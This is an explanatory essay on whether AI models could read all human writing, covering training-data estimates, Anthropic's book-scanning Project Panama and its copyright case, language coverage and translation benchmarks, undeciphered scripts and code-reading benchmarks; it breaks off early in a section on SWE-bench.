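Epoch has revised its forecast once. In 2022 it estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that year, but developers did not run out. Researchers had found that carefully filtered Web text could work better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate could well rise again, because it partly depends on how well developers can filter and reuse text. Epoch does not appear to have revised it since June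 2024.

### What developers have disclosed

Two of the largest corpora disclosed since then belong to Chinese developers. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than the 24 trillion that Epoch's trend implied. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical paper from DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 32 trillion for the smaller. Both are below the trend, which implied about 58 trillion for 2026.

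| Body of text | Estimated size in tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus as a percentage of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 25 |
| Usable distinct text on the indexed Web | about 100 trillion | 33 |
| Indexed Web | 510 trillion | 6.5 |
| Whole Web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1.1 |

These percentages compare sizes and do not measure how much of each body of text the model has read. DeepSeek's corpus may include text from outside the Web, and the estimates in the middle column are uncertain.

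Falling below the trend for one year only slightly weakens Epoch's forecast. If corpora grew from 33 trillion tokens in 2026 at the old rate, they would still reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. The bigger problem is that DeepSeek's corpus is slightly smaller than Alibaba's was a year earlier. If the leading developers have stopped enlarging their corpora, training data may never catch up with the stock of text. Two companies with different budgets are too few to establish this, and outsiders cannot check the models that would settle the question.

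OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of the corpora behind their leading models, so outsiders can only infer it from estimates of computing power. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Villalobos and colleagues started from about 5 × 10^25 calculations, which by the formula above implies about 13 trillion tokens. Ten times the computing would imply about 41 trillion. The formula works only if a company followed the 20-token rule, and companies often don't. In one lawsuit, Anthropic gave the opposing lawyers a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still fighting over it two months later.

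Published totals are also ambiguous, because a developer might count every token the model processed or only the distinct ones. Our World in Data (2026), which publishes Epoch's figures on training data, defines dataset size as the number of distinct items, however often the model is trained on them, but a company's own total may not follow that definition. If a developer trained three times on the same 10 trillion tokens and reported 30 trillion, the model would still have read only 10 trillion tokens of distinct text. Totals also include code and text in many languages, and some include text that other models wrote.

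### What developers use in place of new text

Machine-written training text, usually called *synthetic data*, is the most important substitute. Alibaba reported that its earlier models had produced trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's corpus, including textbooks, questions with answers and code.

Synthetic data works best where a program can check the result. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times, the program can discard the wrong answers, and the developer can train the next model on the rest. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves olympiad geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic data. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check a history of the Ottoman Empire or a letter of condolence.

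Training repeatedly on unchecked model output can also damage a model. Suppose a village appears on one human-written page in a million. A model may generate a million pages without mentioning it, and the next model, if trained only on those pages, would then learn nothing about it. Over several generations of models, rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear and the output becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on synthetic data mixed, but considered such data one of the most promising ways around a shortage of human text.

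DeepSeek also trains its models further after they have read the main corpus. For its V4 models, it first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. Much of the learning in this later training comes from the models' own attempts, so a developer can improve a model considerably without collecting more human writing.

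Developers can also train larger models on the same text. Epoch estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing before progress levelled off. Hiring writers would be much less effective. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day of the year, they would produce about 70 trillion words, or roughly 90 trillion tokens, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

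These substitutes may produce better models, but they don't bring a model any closer to having read all human writing. They also add to the machine-generated literature that Kurzweil's 2029 forecast includes. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek's entire corpus for V4-Pro.

### Private messages and paid-for text

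There is probably more private writing than text on the indexed Web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around 760 trillion tokens, but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. They estimated the text on individual platforms and scaled up by each one's share of Web traffic. Scaling up from Facebook gave 3,000 trillion tokens, and from Reddit, a public platform used as a check, 140 trillion.

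For instant messages, they started from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020 and calculated 165 trillion tokens a year. They appear to have made a mistake in converting the average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, multiplying by 0.8 instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7 tokens, which raises the total to nearly 260 trillion a year. For email, they guessed that a tenth of messages are unique and average 50 words, which comes to some 625 trillion tokens a year, more than the median estimate for the entire indexed Web.

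Epoch did not expect developers to train on much of the text in closed platforms and private messages. Training on it would seriously violate people's privacy and probably bring lawsuits, and competing companies hold the messages on separate systems. The average message is also short and fairly uninformative to anyone but its recipient. Adding this text to the stock would postpone exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because training corpora grow so fast in the forecast. The omission matters much more to a claim that a model has read all human writing, because this text is a large part of what people now write.

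Newspapers, academic journals and other paywalled publications are easier to obtain, since their owners are often willing to sell access. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure high-quality text and sometimes paying for it. Each contract covers only one company's models, and competitors must negotiate their own. Different models may therefore be trained on quite different parts of the paywalled text.

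### How many books there are

Books make up a small share of the world's text. The bibliographic company ISBNdb lists 111,978,817 searchable books, according to Savage Minds' *Project Panama*. The list probably misses many older titles, because publishers have used ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, only since about 1970. It may also include several editions of the same title. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million distinct books existed.

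Villalobos and colleagues measured 301 e-books and found an average length of about 587,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens. If that length were typical, all the books in the world would total 16 to 18 trillion tokens. The sample comes from a collection of mostly modern e-books, and the true figure could easily be half or double this. Even so, every book ever published would probably fit into a corpus the size of DeepSeek's.

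A developer that can train on 33 trillion tokens has enough computing power to read all the books, but getting hold of them is difficult. Google reported in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, mostly from libraries. Other developers cannot simply download those scans. No comparable count covers all scanning projects, and their collections overlap.

### Project Panama

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to obtain "all the books in the world", and a copyright lawsuit made its methods public. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. At the average length above,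 seven million copies would come to about one trillion tokens, less if many were duplicates.

Anthropic later became concerned about the legal risk of training on pirated books. In February 2024, it hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent publishers a few enquiries about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team began buying printed books in bulk, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw away the paper. Each book became a file containing page images and searchable text.

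An AI start-up wanted to keep its book-scanning project quiet. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces part of a *Washington Post* report on documents that a judge had just unsealed. One of them begins, "Project Panama is our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world".

The exact number of books remains unclear. The court wrote of "millions", while IBTimes UK's *Inside Project Panama*, drawing on the *Post*, mentions contractors' proposals to scan between 500,000 and two million in six months, which may differ from the number actually scanned. The *Post*'s podcast, Post Reports, put the spending at tens of millions of dollars. If the total was near two million books, each cost less than $50, and together they would contain about 0.3 trillion tokens, less than one percent of a corpus like DeepSeek's. According to the court, Anthropic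 valued the books for their well-organised facts and the kind of writing an editor would approve of.

The company trained two models on different subsets of its scanned books, each only a fraction of the scans. Engineers chose subsets of the library, compared the results of training on more or fewer books, and changed the selection over time. The company intended to keep the remaining scans "forever", whether or not any model trained on them. A company that has gathered every book may still train a model only on the books that improve its answers.

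Anthropic was not the only company to use pirate libraries. Storyboard18's *Inside Project Panama* reports that Meta employees discussed downloading them, and that OpenAI acknowledged downloading similar collections, which it later deleted.

### What copyright law allows

In his order of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup treated training, scanning and the keeping of pirated copies differently. He applied the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the work.

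Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use because training is a very different use from reading them for their contents. The authors argued that the model would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that the same complaint could apply to teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one for its own library and did not redistribute it. Destroying the paper copies helped Anthropic's case because it left the company with no more copies than it had bought. But Alsup refused to excuse the library of pirated books, even if some of them were later used for training.

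Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*, the settlement covers more than 480,000 works at a little over $3,000 each before costs, and the company must destroy its pirated files. The payment per work is at least sixty times what Anthropic seems to have paid to buy and scan a used book, so other developers have a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them.

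The legal position could still change. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if they had. Thubron writes in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that the settlement sets no binding national precedent, because no appeals court will review the ruling. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that some authors and publishers withdrew from the settlement and are suing separately.

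For now, buying and scanning books looks like the safest legal route in the United States for a developer without a licence, and demand for printed books has risen. ISBNdb arranges orders of up to a million books for AI companies and advertises older books as free of machine-written text. Fortune (2026) interviewed a Dutch dealer in old and rare books who had received an unexpected bulk order by email. He does not sell in bulk, because his books are expensive and he rarely sells more than one at a time by email. Cheap used copies are easier to get. Destructive scanning is poorly suited to books that survive in only a few copies, and libraries are unlikely to lend books that will be cut up for scanning.

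The pace of scanning is also a problem for a 2029 deadline. If Google's count of 130 million books is about right and its 40 million scans were available to everyone, about 90 million books would still need scanning. The fastest proposal for Project Panama was two million books in six months. At that rate, one project would scan about 13 million books between October 2026 and the end of 2029. Scanning all 90 million by then would take about seven such projects, each choosing different books and sharing the results. The companies that could pay for this are competitors and have so far kept their libraries to themselves.

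## How many written languages models can understand

A model can understand a scanned book only if it can read the book's language. People write in thousands of languages, and a forecast that machines will understand all human writing covers all of them. But English accounts for about 40 percent of the documents in Common Crawl, and a few dozen other languages account for most of the rest.

### Languages, writing systems and coverage

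Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. ICCROM's *UNESCO World Atlas of Languages* gives UNESCO's count of 8,324 documented languages, of which around 7,000 are still in use. Many of them have no writing for a machine to read. According to Ethnologue's *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)*, based on the 2025 edition, 4,153 living languages have a developed writing system and about 3,000 probably have none.

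The figure of 4,153 is a rough guide to how many languages have something to read. Some alphabets are little used because few speakers ever learned them. But Ethnologue doesn't list scripts that people use mainly for texting, such as Latin letters for a language with its own script, although people write a great deal this way. It also leaves out most ancient languages.

Free training text now exists for many of these languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorts five billion documents from nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots into 1,868 combinations of language and script. But for many of these combinations, almost all the text comes from the Bible or Wikipedia.

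Meta has the broadest translation system that anyone has tested. It translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, according to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). Google expanded Google Translate, the most widely used system, to 133 languages in 2022. It announced its largest expansion, of 110 languages, in 2024 (Caswell, *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*). It has added very few since then, and the total is now almost 250 (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

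| Corpus or system | Languages | Percentage of 4,153 written languages |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 (training text) | 1,868 | 45 |
| Omnilingual MT, translating from | 1,600 | 39 |
| Omnilingual MT, translating into | about 1,200 | 29 |
| Omnilingual MT, understanding "sufficiently well" | over 400 | 10 |
| Google Translate | almost 250 | 6 |
| Qwen3 (general language model) | 119 | 3 |

The first four percentages are slightly too high, because both research groups generally count a language twice if people write it in two scripts.

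In their abstract, Alastruey and colleagues say their system is close to solving the "understanding" part of translation for all 1,600 languages. In their introduction, they say it raises the number of languages understood sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400, and claim only "non-trivial performance" for translation from the full 1,600. The figure of just over 400 is the better guide to how many languages a machine can read, since a non-trivial translation may still contain many errors.

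Coverage is much higher when measured by people than by languages. Slightly less than half the world's population has one of the 20 most used languages as a mother tongue, and 88 percent speak one of the top 200 as a first or second language. Yao says that Google Translate supports 95 percent of the world's population. Coverage would probably be even higher if measured by the amount of text. A forecast about most human writing could therefore come true if models understood a few hundred languages, but they would have to understand thousands to cover all of it.

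### How a model learns a language from little text

A model can learn to understand a language from much less text than a child hears while learning to speak, because it learns most of what it needs from other languages. Some of this learning carries over through shared tokens. In Tok Pisin, an English-based creole of Papua New Guinea, the word for hospital is *haus sik*. A model trained on English already has tokens for pieces of these words, or of similar ones, and has learned something about their meanings.

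Languages also share representations inside the model. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts according to the surrounding words. A model trained on English and Spanish together can predict both more efficiently if it uses similar vectors for "hospital" in both languages, because it doesn't have to learn everything about hospitals twice. A fact it learned from English text then becomes partly available in Spanish.

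Developers of translation systems can train for this directly. They build an *encoder*, which converts a whole sentence into a vector, and adjust it until sentences that translate each other have nearly the same vector. If f is the encoder, the aim is

f("The river is high") ≈ f("El río está alto")

A second program, the *decoder*, learns to write English from such vectors. It can then translate into English from any language whose sentences the encoder maps to the right vectors, even without training on that language pair. Meta built one of its two Omnilingual designs around this kind of encoder.

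Sharing works best between closely related languages. Caswell credits PaLM 2, an earlier Google language model, with helping Google Translate learn Awadhi and Marwadi, which are close to Hindi, and the French creoles of Mauritius and the Seychelles. Alastruey and colleagues found the same pattern. Translation quality generally rose with the number of translated documents, most of them single sentences, and improved clearly above about 40,000 and again above a million. But their system also did well on some languages with fewer than 1,000. When the researchers checked these by hand, many seemed very similar to a language with plenty of text.

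Developers can also make more translated text by machine, usually through *back-translation*. To build a system that translates English into Quechua, for instance, a developer first trains a rough system that translates Quechua into English and runs it on a large amount of ordinary Quechua text. The developer then trains the main system on the resulting pairs, with the machine-made English as input and the original Quechua as the correct output. The English may be clumsy, but the main system learns to write Quechua from sentences that people wrote.

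Back-translation is less helpful for reading a language than for writing it. A system that translates Quechua into English would train on Quechua sentences written by another machine. If that machine never learned a certain verb ending, the ending won't appear in those sentences. The method also needs a decent translation system to start from. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, simulated a shortage by cutting their translated sentences from about five million to 80,000. The quality score of their German–English back-translation system fell from 28.3 to 13.5. Meta nevertheless made about 135 million back-translated sentences in more than 2,000 languages.

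Human translations are better but hard to commission. Alastruey and colleagues explain that in many small communities, older people speak the community's language fluently, but their second language is a national one such as Spanish. Younger people who have moved to cities are more likely to know English but often speak the community's language less well. The team therefore let translators work from languages other than English, such as from Spanish into K'iche', a Mayan language, and obtained new training translations for 108 languages with extremely little text.

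### Where shared learning breaks down

A language whose script is rare on the Web benefits less from shared tokens, and its text often takes more tokens to write. Developers choose a model's tokens mainly by how often sequences of characters occur in a sample of text. Common English words get a token each, while a script that is missing from the vocabulary has to be spelled out in bytes.

"I want water" is three tokens in a typical vocabulary. In Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia's government, the sentence is ውሃ እፈልጋለሁ. It has eight characters and a space. Each Amharic character takes up three bytes and the space takes one, so a vocabulary without Amharic characters needs

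8 × 3 + 1 = 25 tokens

This is more than eight times the English figure. Even if the vocabulary had a token for every Amharic character, the sentence would need nine tokens, three times as many as in English. When Amharic takes eight times as many tokens, a context window that holds eight English novels has room for about one in Amharic. A user who pays by the token also pays eight times as much for the same content, and the model has to process each word from fragments that mean nothing alone. Newer vocabularies reduce the problem. Meta gave Omnilingual MT a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and improved the way it splits neglected scripts.

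Finding the text is also difficult. Penedo and colleagues used a program that labels each Web page with one of about 1,880 languages. Pages in a language without a label are discarded or filed under another language. The program also makes many mistakes on languages that are rare or closely related to others. For Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers, the best model was trained after discarding almost 65 percent of the pages labelled as Swahili. For a language with only a few hundred genuine pages, wrongly labelled ones could easily outnumber them.

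### Comprehension tests and translated questions

The best-known test of reading in many languages is Belebele, which Meta released in 2023. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, which people translated from English, and covers 122 language varieties. Global-MMLU, from 2024, is a translation of MMLU, a large set of English exam questions on subjects from law to physics. It covers a broader range of subjects than Belebele but only 42 languages. INCLUDE instead uses questions from exams that people take in their own countries and languages.

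*Apertus* (2025), a technical paper on a family of open Swiss language models, gives scores for several models on these exams. It uses versions of INCLUDE that cover 44 and 45 languages, and the scores below are for the 44-language version.

| Model | MMLU, in English (%) | Global-MMLU (%) | INCLUDE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 65.2 | 58.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.9 | 57.4 | 50.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 55.0 | 46.6 | 43.0 |
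| OLMo2-7B | 60.5 | 41.1 | 33.8 |

Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed every time would score about 25 percent. OLMo2-7B beats guessing by 35.5 points in English, 16.1 points on the translated questions and only 8.8 points on the local exams. OLMo2-32B clearly beats Apertus-70B in English but loses to it by a similar margin on INCLUDE. A good score in English is evidently rather weak evidence that a model reads other languages well.

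These are fairly small open models from 2025, and the leading commercial models do better in most languages. The scores are also averages, so the gap between English and the lowest-scoring of the 42 or 44 languages must be wider than the average gap of 7 to 19 points on Global-MMLU. None of these exams covers most of the world's written languages, and more than 3,000 of those languages have no standard comprehension test.

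Translated tests allow a direct comparison, since every language gets the same questions, but they distort the scores in both directions. A mistranslation can make the right answer wrong, which lowers a model's score for no fault of its own. Penedo and colleagues note that many tests outside English are machine translations, some with English words left in. Of the 197 tests they tried in nine languages, they kept 84. (They wanted tests that would separate small models early in training, so some of the rejected ones may work well for stronger models.)

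Other effects inflate the models' scores. Translated text tends to keep the word order and vocabulary of the original, so it is easier than native writing for a model that knows English best. A model may also remember the English question and its answer. Translation also leaves the subject matter unchanged. Global-MMLU classifies 28 percent of MMLU's questions as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, usually a Western one. A model that answers a question about American law in Yoruba has shown some ability to read Yoruba, but it may still be unable to understand a Nigerian newspaper.

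Omnilingual MT's widest test has a similar weakness. To cover 1,560 languages, Alastruey and colleagues used the Gospel of John, because hardly any other text exists in so many. For the test, they left it out of the translations used in training, but they acknowledge that the Bible is narrow, often old-fashioned and likely to be in models' training text already. A model that recognises a few names and phrases in an unfamiliar language may produce the right English verse from memory. The team also wrote a test called BOUQuET from scratch in several languages and had people translate it into others, for a total of 275. BOUQuET is stronger evidence about ordinary reading, but it covers only about a sixth as many languages.

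### The 2017 Metaculus question

Translation scores are also tempting resolution criteria for forecasts because they are precise and researchers publish them regularly. Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017) asked the forecasting site's users when machine translation would match professional translators. Under its rules, they were predicting something narrower, the year a system translating English into French would reach a BLEU score of 45.

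BLEU compares a machine's translation with one by a person. It counts what fraction of the machine's single words also appear in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If these fractions are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the machine's translation is too short, in which case it is lower. Researchers normally calculate the score over thousands of sentences, but a single sentence is enough to show the trouble with it.

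Suppose the human version is "The minister denied that she had written the letters" and the machine version is "The minister admitted that she had written the letters". Eight of the nine words match, along with six of eight word pairs, four of seven three-word runs and three of six four-word runs. The machine version scores about 66, well above the threshold, even though it means the opposite of the original. "According to the politician, the letters were not hers" is roughly right, yet it scores 0 because it shares no three-word run with the human version. Similarly, a system that translated "pen" as a writing pen in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box would usually lose only a few points.

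The threshold was also lower than the question's title suggested. The best score at the time was 40.56, and the question described 50 as comparable to professional translation. The question's writers chose 45 as roughly the midpoint. According to Metaculus, 160 people made forecasts. Their median date was January 2021, and half of the combined forecast fell between August 2019 and August 2023. The question resolved on 2 October 2018, more than two years before the median date.

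The score of 45.6 that Edunov and colleagues reported for English–French in 2018 probably settled the question. The same translations scored 43.8 under a more standardised way of separating words and punctuation. The 45.6 was for news stories from 2014, and the system scored 37.85 on stories from 2013. DeepL, a commercial translation service, scored 45.9 on the 2014 stories, but the rules required a research paper.

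Without back-translation, Edunov and colleagues' system scored 42.9, too low to meet the threshold. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) later examined whether gains of this kind come partly from the way test sets are made. A French–English test set contains some sentences first written in English and others first written in French. When a system translates the English version of a sentence first written in French, its input is already a translation, and it is in effect recovering the original French. Earlier studies had found that back-translation helped a great deal on such sentences. When Bogoychev and Sennrich looked only at sentences first written in the language being translated, systems trained with the opposite method, on machine translations of source-language text, usually scored higher.

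The forecast resolved properly under its own rules, and sooner than nearly everyone had expected, which is evidence of fast progress in translation. The result doesn't show whether a machine translated as well as a professional, much less whether it understood the news.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the Web, so models have had little chance to learn it in training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to test whether a model could learn a language from a description. They gave models material from a Kalamang grammar written by one of the team, the linguist Eline Visser, along with a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences.

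They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences matched a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The next year, Google put the whole grammar into the much larger context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

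Researchers at the University of Amsterdam tested the grammar book's explanations and its translated example sentences separately, and found that nearly all the model's improvement came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. A small conventional translation system trained on the Kalamang examples did about as well as a language model with the book.

This result is quite encouraging for translation, because a few hundred good sentences with translations are easier to collect than a complete grammar, and linguists have already published such examples for many languages. But it is a poor result for machine reading in the fuller sense. The model could explain a rule about Kalamang verbs, since the grammar book is in English, but the book's explanations did little to help it read a Kalamang sentence.

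### Writing that few or no people can read

Some of the oldest writing is in languages that scholars know well but on surfaces that have broken or worn away, and machines have already helped to restore it. DeepMind's Ithaca, a neural network released in 2022, was trained on tens of thousands of ancient Greek inscriptions to fill in missing letters. Its makers tested it by hiding letters that were still legible. Ithaca restored 62 percent of the hidden passages correctly, historians working alone managed 25 percent, and historians who could see its suggestions reached 72 percent. On a stone with real damage, nobody can check the answer, and the most predictable wording may not be what the carver wrote, so a restoration is better treated as a proposal than as text a machine has read.

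Much writing in cuneiform, the script of ancient Mesopotamia, remains unread mainly because too few people can read it. Museums hold hundreds of thousands of clay tablets, and specialists have translated only some of them. Models have enough translated examples to learn from, at least in Akkadian and Sumerian, so more computing and better photographs could let them read many of the untranslated tablets.

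Undeciphered scripts are much harder. Linear B, a script used in Crete and mainland Greece over three thousand years ago, was undeciphered until 1952, when the architect Michael Ventris worked out that it recorded an early form of Greek. In 2019, a program by Jiaming Luo and colleagues matched about two thirds of a set of Linear B words with their Greek equivalents, which it could do because it had Greek to compare them with.

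Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can make a reasonable guess at how some of it sounded. But its language doesn't clearly match any known one, and only about 7,400 signs survive, mostly in short records of goods. Scholars have worked out a few things from these records. For example, on several tablets the word *ku-ro* stands before a number equal to the sum of the entries above it, so it almost certainly means "total".

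The amount of text needed to decipher a script depends heavily on whether its language is known. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to estimate this amount for ciphers. If a cipher replaces each English letter with another, there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, and identifying the right one takes about 88 bits. English is predictable enough that each letter of a message supplies roughly 3.2 bits towards ruling out wrong keys, so a message of about 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2) should have only one sensible solution. By this standard, 7,400 signs would be plenty if Linear A recorded a language that scholars knew.

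Scholars don't know the language of Linear A, so they would also have to recover its vocabulary, and the tablets may not contain enough information to do that. Suppose three words each appear once, each on a list of food and each followed by the number 5. They could mean figs, barley and olives, but swapping the figs and the barley would fit the tablets equally well. A faster computer could list all such readings sooner, but choosing between them would take new evidence, such as a longer text, a related language or an inscription with a translation beside it. Archaeologists have not found any of these for Linear A so far.

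## Whether models can read and understand all code

Code does not have the problem that keeps Linear A unread, because people designed every programming language and nearly every one has a compiler or interpreter, which lets a computer run code written in it. Being able to run code also makes a model's reading of it easier to check than its reading of prose. If a model predicts that a program will print 7, an examiner can run the program to check.

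### How much source code there is

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, copies public source code from GitHub, the most popular code-sharing site, and from other sites. In its activity report for 2025, Software Heritage (2026) counted over 27 billion distinct files from 421 million projects, taking up about two million gigabytes. By March 2026 it had 28 billion files.

Open collections show how much code developers can use for training. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a collection built on Software Heritage's records from September 2023. Its training version held about 550 billion tokens. The successor, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, takes its code directly from GitHub and contains 113.7 terabytes from 224 million projects. Filtering leaves 15.9 terabytes for training, or about 4.9 trillion tokens.

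That is about 15 percent of the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training corpus. At the same number of bytes per token, the unfiltered collection would be about 35 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek's corpus. A large developer could therefore train on nearly all the public code on GitHub, but would have little reason to, because so much of it is near-copies and automatically generated files.

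The Stack v3 leaves out much public code. Hugging Face took only the latest version of each project's main branch, without its history, and excluded files whose licences restrict reuse too much. These include the GNU General Public License, so the collection should not contain the Linux kernel, one of the most widely used programs in the world. Other developers may apply different rules. Some of the code isn't human writing. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a 2025 crawl of GitHub includes substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped to write.

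Private code is a bigger omission, and nobody has a reliable count of it. Companies rarely publish the programs that run their banks, telephone networks or cars. Many of the older programs are written in COBOL, a business language from 1959, and kept on machines with no connection to GitHub. In some cases the source code is lost and only the compiled program survives, without the names and comments that help people read it. A company can give a model access to its private code, but competing companies are unlikely to let the same model be trained on all of theirs.

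The full collection covers 770 languages, including some, such as HTML, that describe documents rather than programs. The Online Historical Encyclopaedia of Programming Languages lists almost 9,000, though many never had more than a few users. Common languages such as Python, C and JavaScript dominate the collection, as English dominates the Web.

### Four levels of understanding a program

A programmer who understands some code can usually describe it, predict its output, find out why it fails, and change it without breaking the larger system around it. These abilities can come apart. Suppose a clinic uses this short Python function to find the longest time a patient went between doses of a medicine, given the days of the month on which the patient took one:

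```python
def longest_gap(days):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(days) - 1):
        gap = days[i + 1] - days[i]
        if gap > best:
            best = gap
    return best
```

The function subtracts each day in the list from the one after it and returns the largest difference. A model could guess much of this from the name `longest_gap`. If someone replaced all the names with single letters, the function would run exactly as before, but a reader would have to work out its purpose from the arithmetic.

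A reader has to follow the steps to predict the output for the list [3, 10, 12]. The differences are 7 and 2, so the function returns 7.

For the list [10, 3, 12], the function returns 9, although the patient's longest gap was the 7 days from the 3rd to the 10th. The function is written for days in order, but these are not, so the differences it computes are −7 and 9. Sorting the list first fixes the error.

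Python offers two ways to do that. `sorted(days)` makes a sorted copy, while `days.sort()` rearranges the original list. Suppose another part of the clinic's software keeps a second list of dose sizes, in the same order as the days. If a programmer uses `days.sort()`, the dose from the 10th will appear beside the 3rd. The function returns 7 with either repair, so a test that checks only this number will pass while the patient's record is wrong. A programmer can't see this problem by reading the function alone and has to know how the rest of the system uses the list.

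Descriptions are the hardest of the four to score. Researchers have often used BLEU, which measures word overlap, to compare a model's description with the programmer's own comment. As in translation, BLEU can give a wrong description a high score, because "returns the largest gap" and "returns the smallest gap" share most of their words. Tasks with answers that a computer can check provide better evidence.

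### Predicting output and following unfamiliar rules

CRUXEval, a benchmark that Alex Gu and colleagues released in 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model is given a function and an input and must predict the output without running the code. GPT-4 was right 81 percent of the time when it worked step by step. Models have improved a great deal since then, so functions this short are probably too easy to separate the best ones.

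The results of longer calculations are harder to predict, but failing to predict them is weak evidence of not understanding the code. A programmer who perfectly understands a loop that repeats a million times will run the program instead of working through it on paper, and a model with access to a computer can do the same.

Changing the language also makes prediction harder. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested models on an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. If `days = [3, 10, 12]`, then `days[1]` is 10 in ordinary Python and 3 in the invented version. The researchers told the models about the new rule, but even GPT-4 did worse than it did in ordinary Python. Human programmers would make mistakes too, especially at first, but the result suggests that some of these models' skill consisted of habits learned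 from a lot of ordinary Python. The models are now obsolete, and the experiment is worth repeating with current ones.

### Metaculus's question on competition problems

Programming competitions test a related skill. A contestant reads a description of a problem and writes a short program that must give the right output on inputs the contestant hasn't seen. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) asked when an AI would solve more than 80 percent of such problems on its first try. By March 2025, 139 people had made forecasts. Their median was 2027, and half of the combined forecast fell between 2025 and 2029.

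In September 2025, OpenAI entered a system in the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, under the same time limit as the student teams. It solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The system solved 11 of the 12 (92 percent) on the first submission, which is well above the threshold and came more than a year before the median date.

The contest differed from the test in the question, though. The phrase "competition-level" probably refers to the hardest category in APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems that appeared a month before the question opened. One contest with 12 problems is a much smaller sample, although its problems are harder than most in APPS. "First try" also had a looser meaning at the contest, because OpenAI's models wrote several candidate solutions and one model chose which to submit, whereas a benchmark normally scores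 a single answer. Even so, a system that can win the world finals would very likely score above 80 percent on the older problems, so the forecasters were probably somewhat too cautious.

Competition problems are a poor guide to whether a model can read existing code, because the model writes each program from scratch. Most professional programmers spend their time on code that someone else wrote.

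### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, comes closer to that work. Its problems are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report or request, along with the project's code from before programmers dealt with it, and has to write the change. To fix a bug, it has to find out why the program fails. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that it hasn't broken other features.

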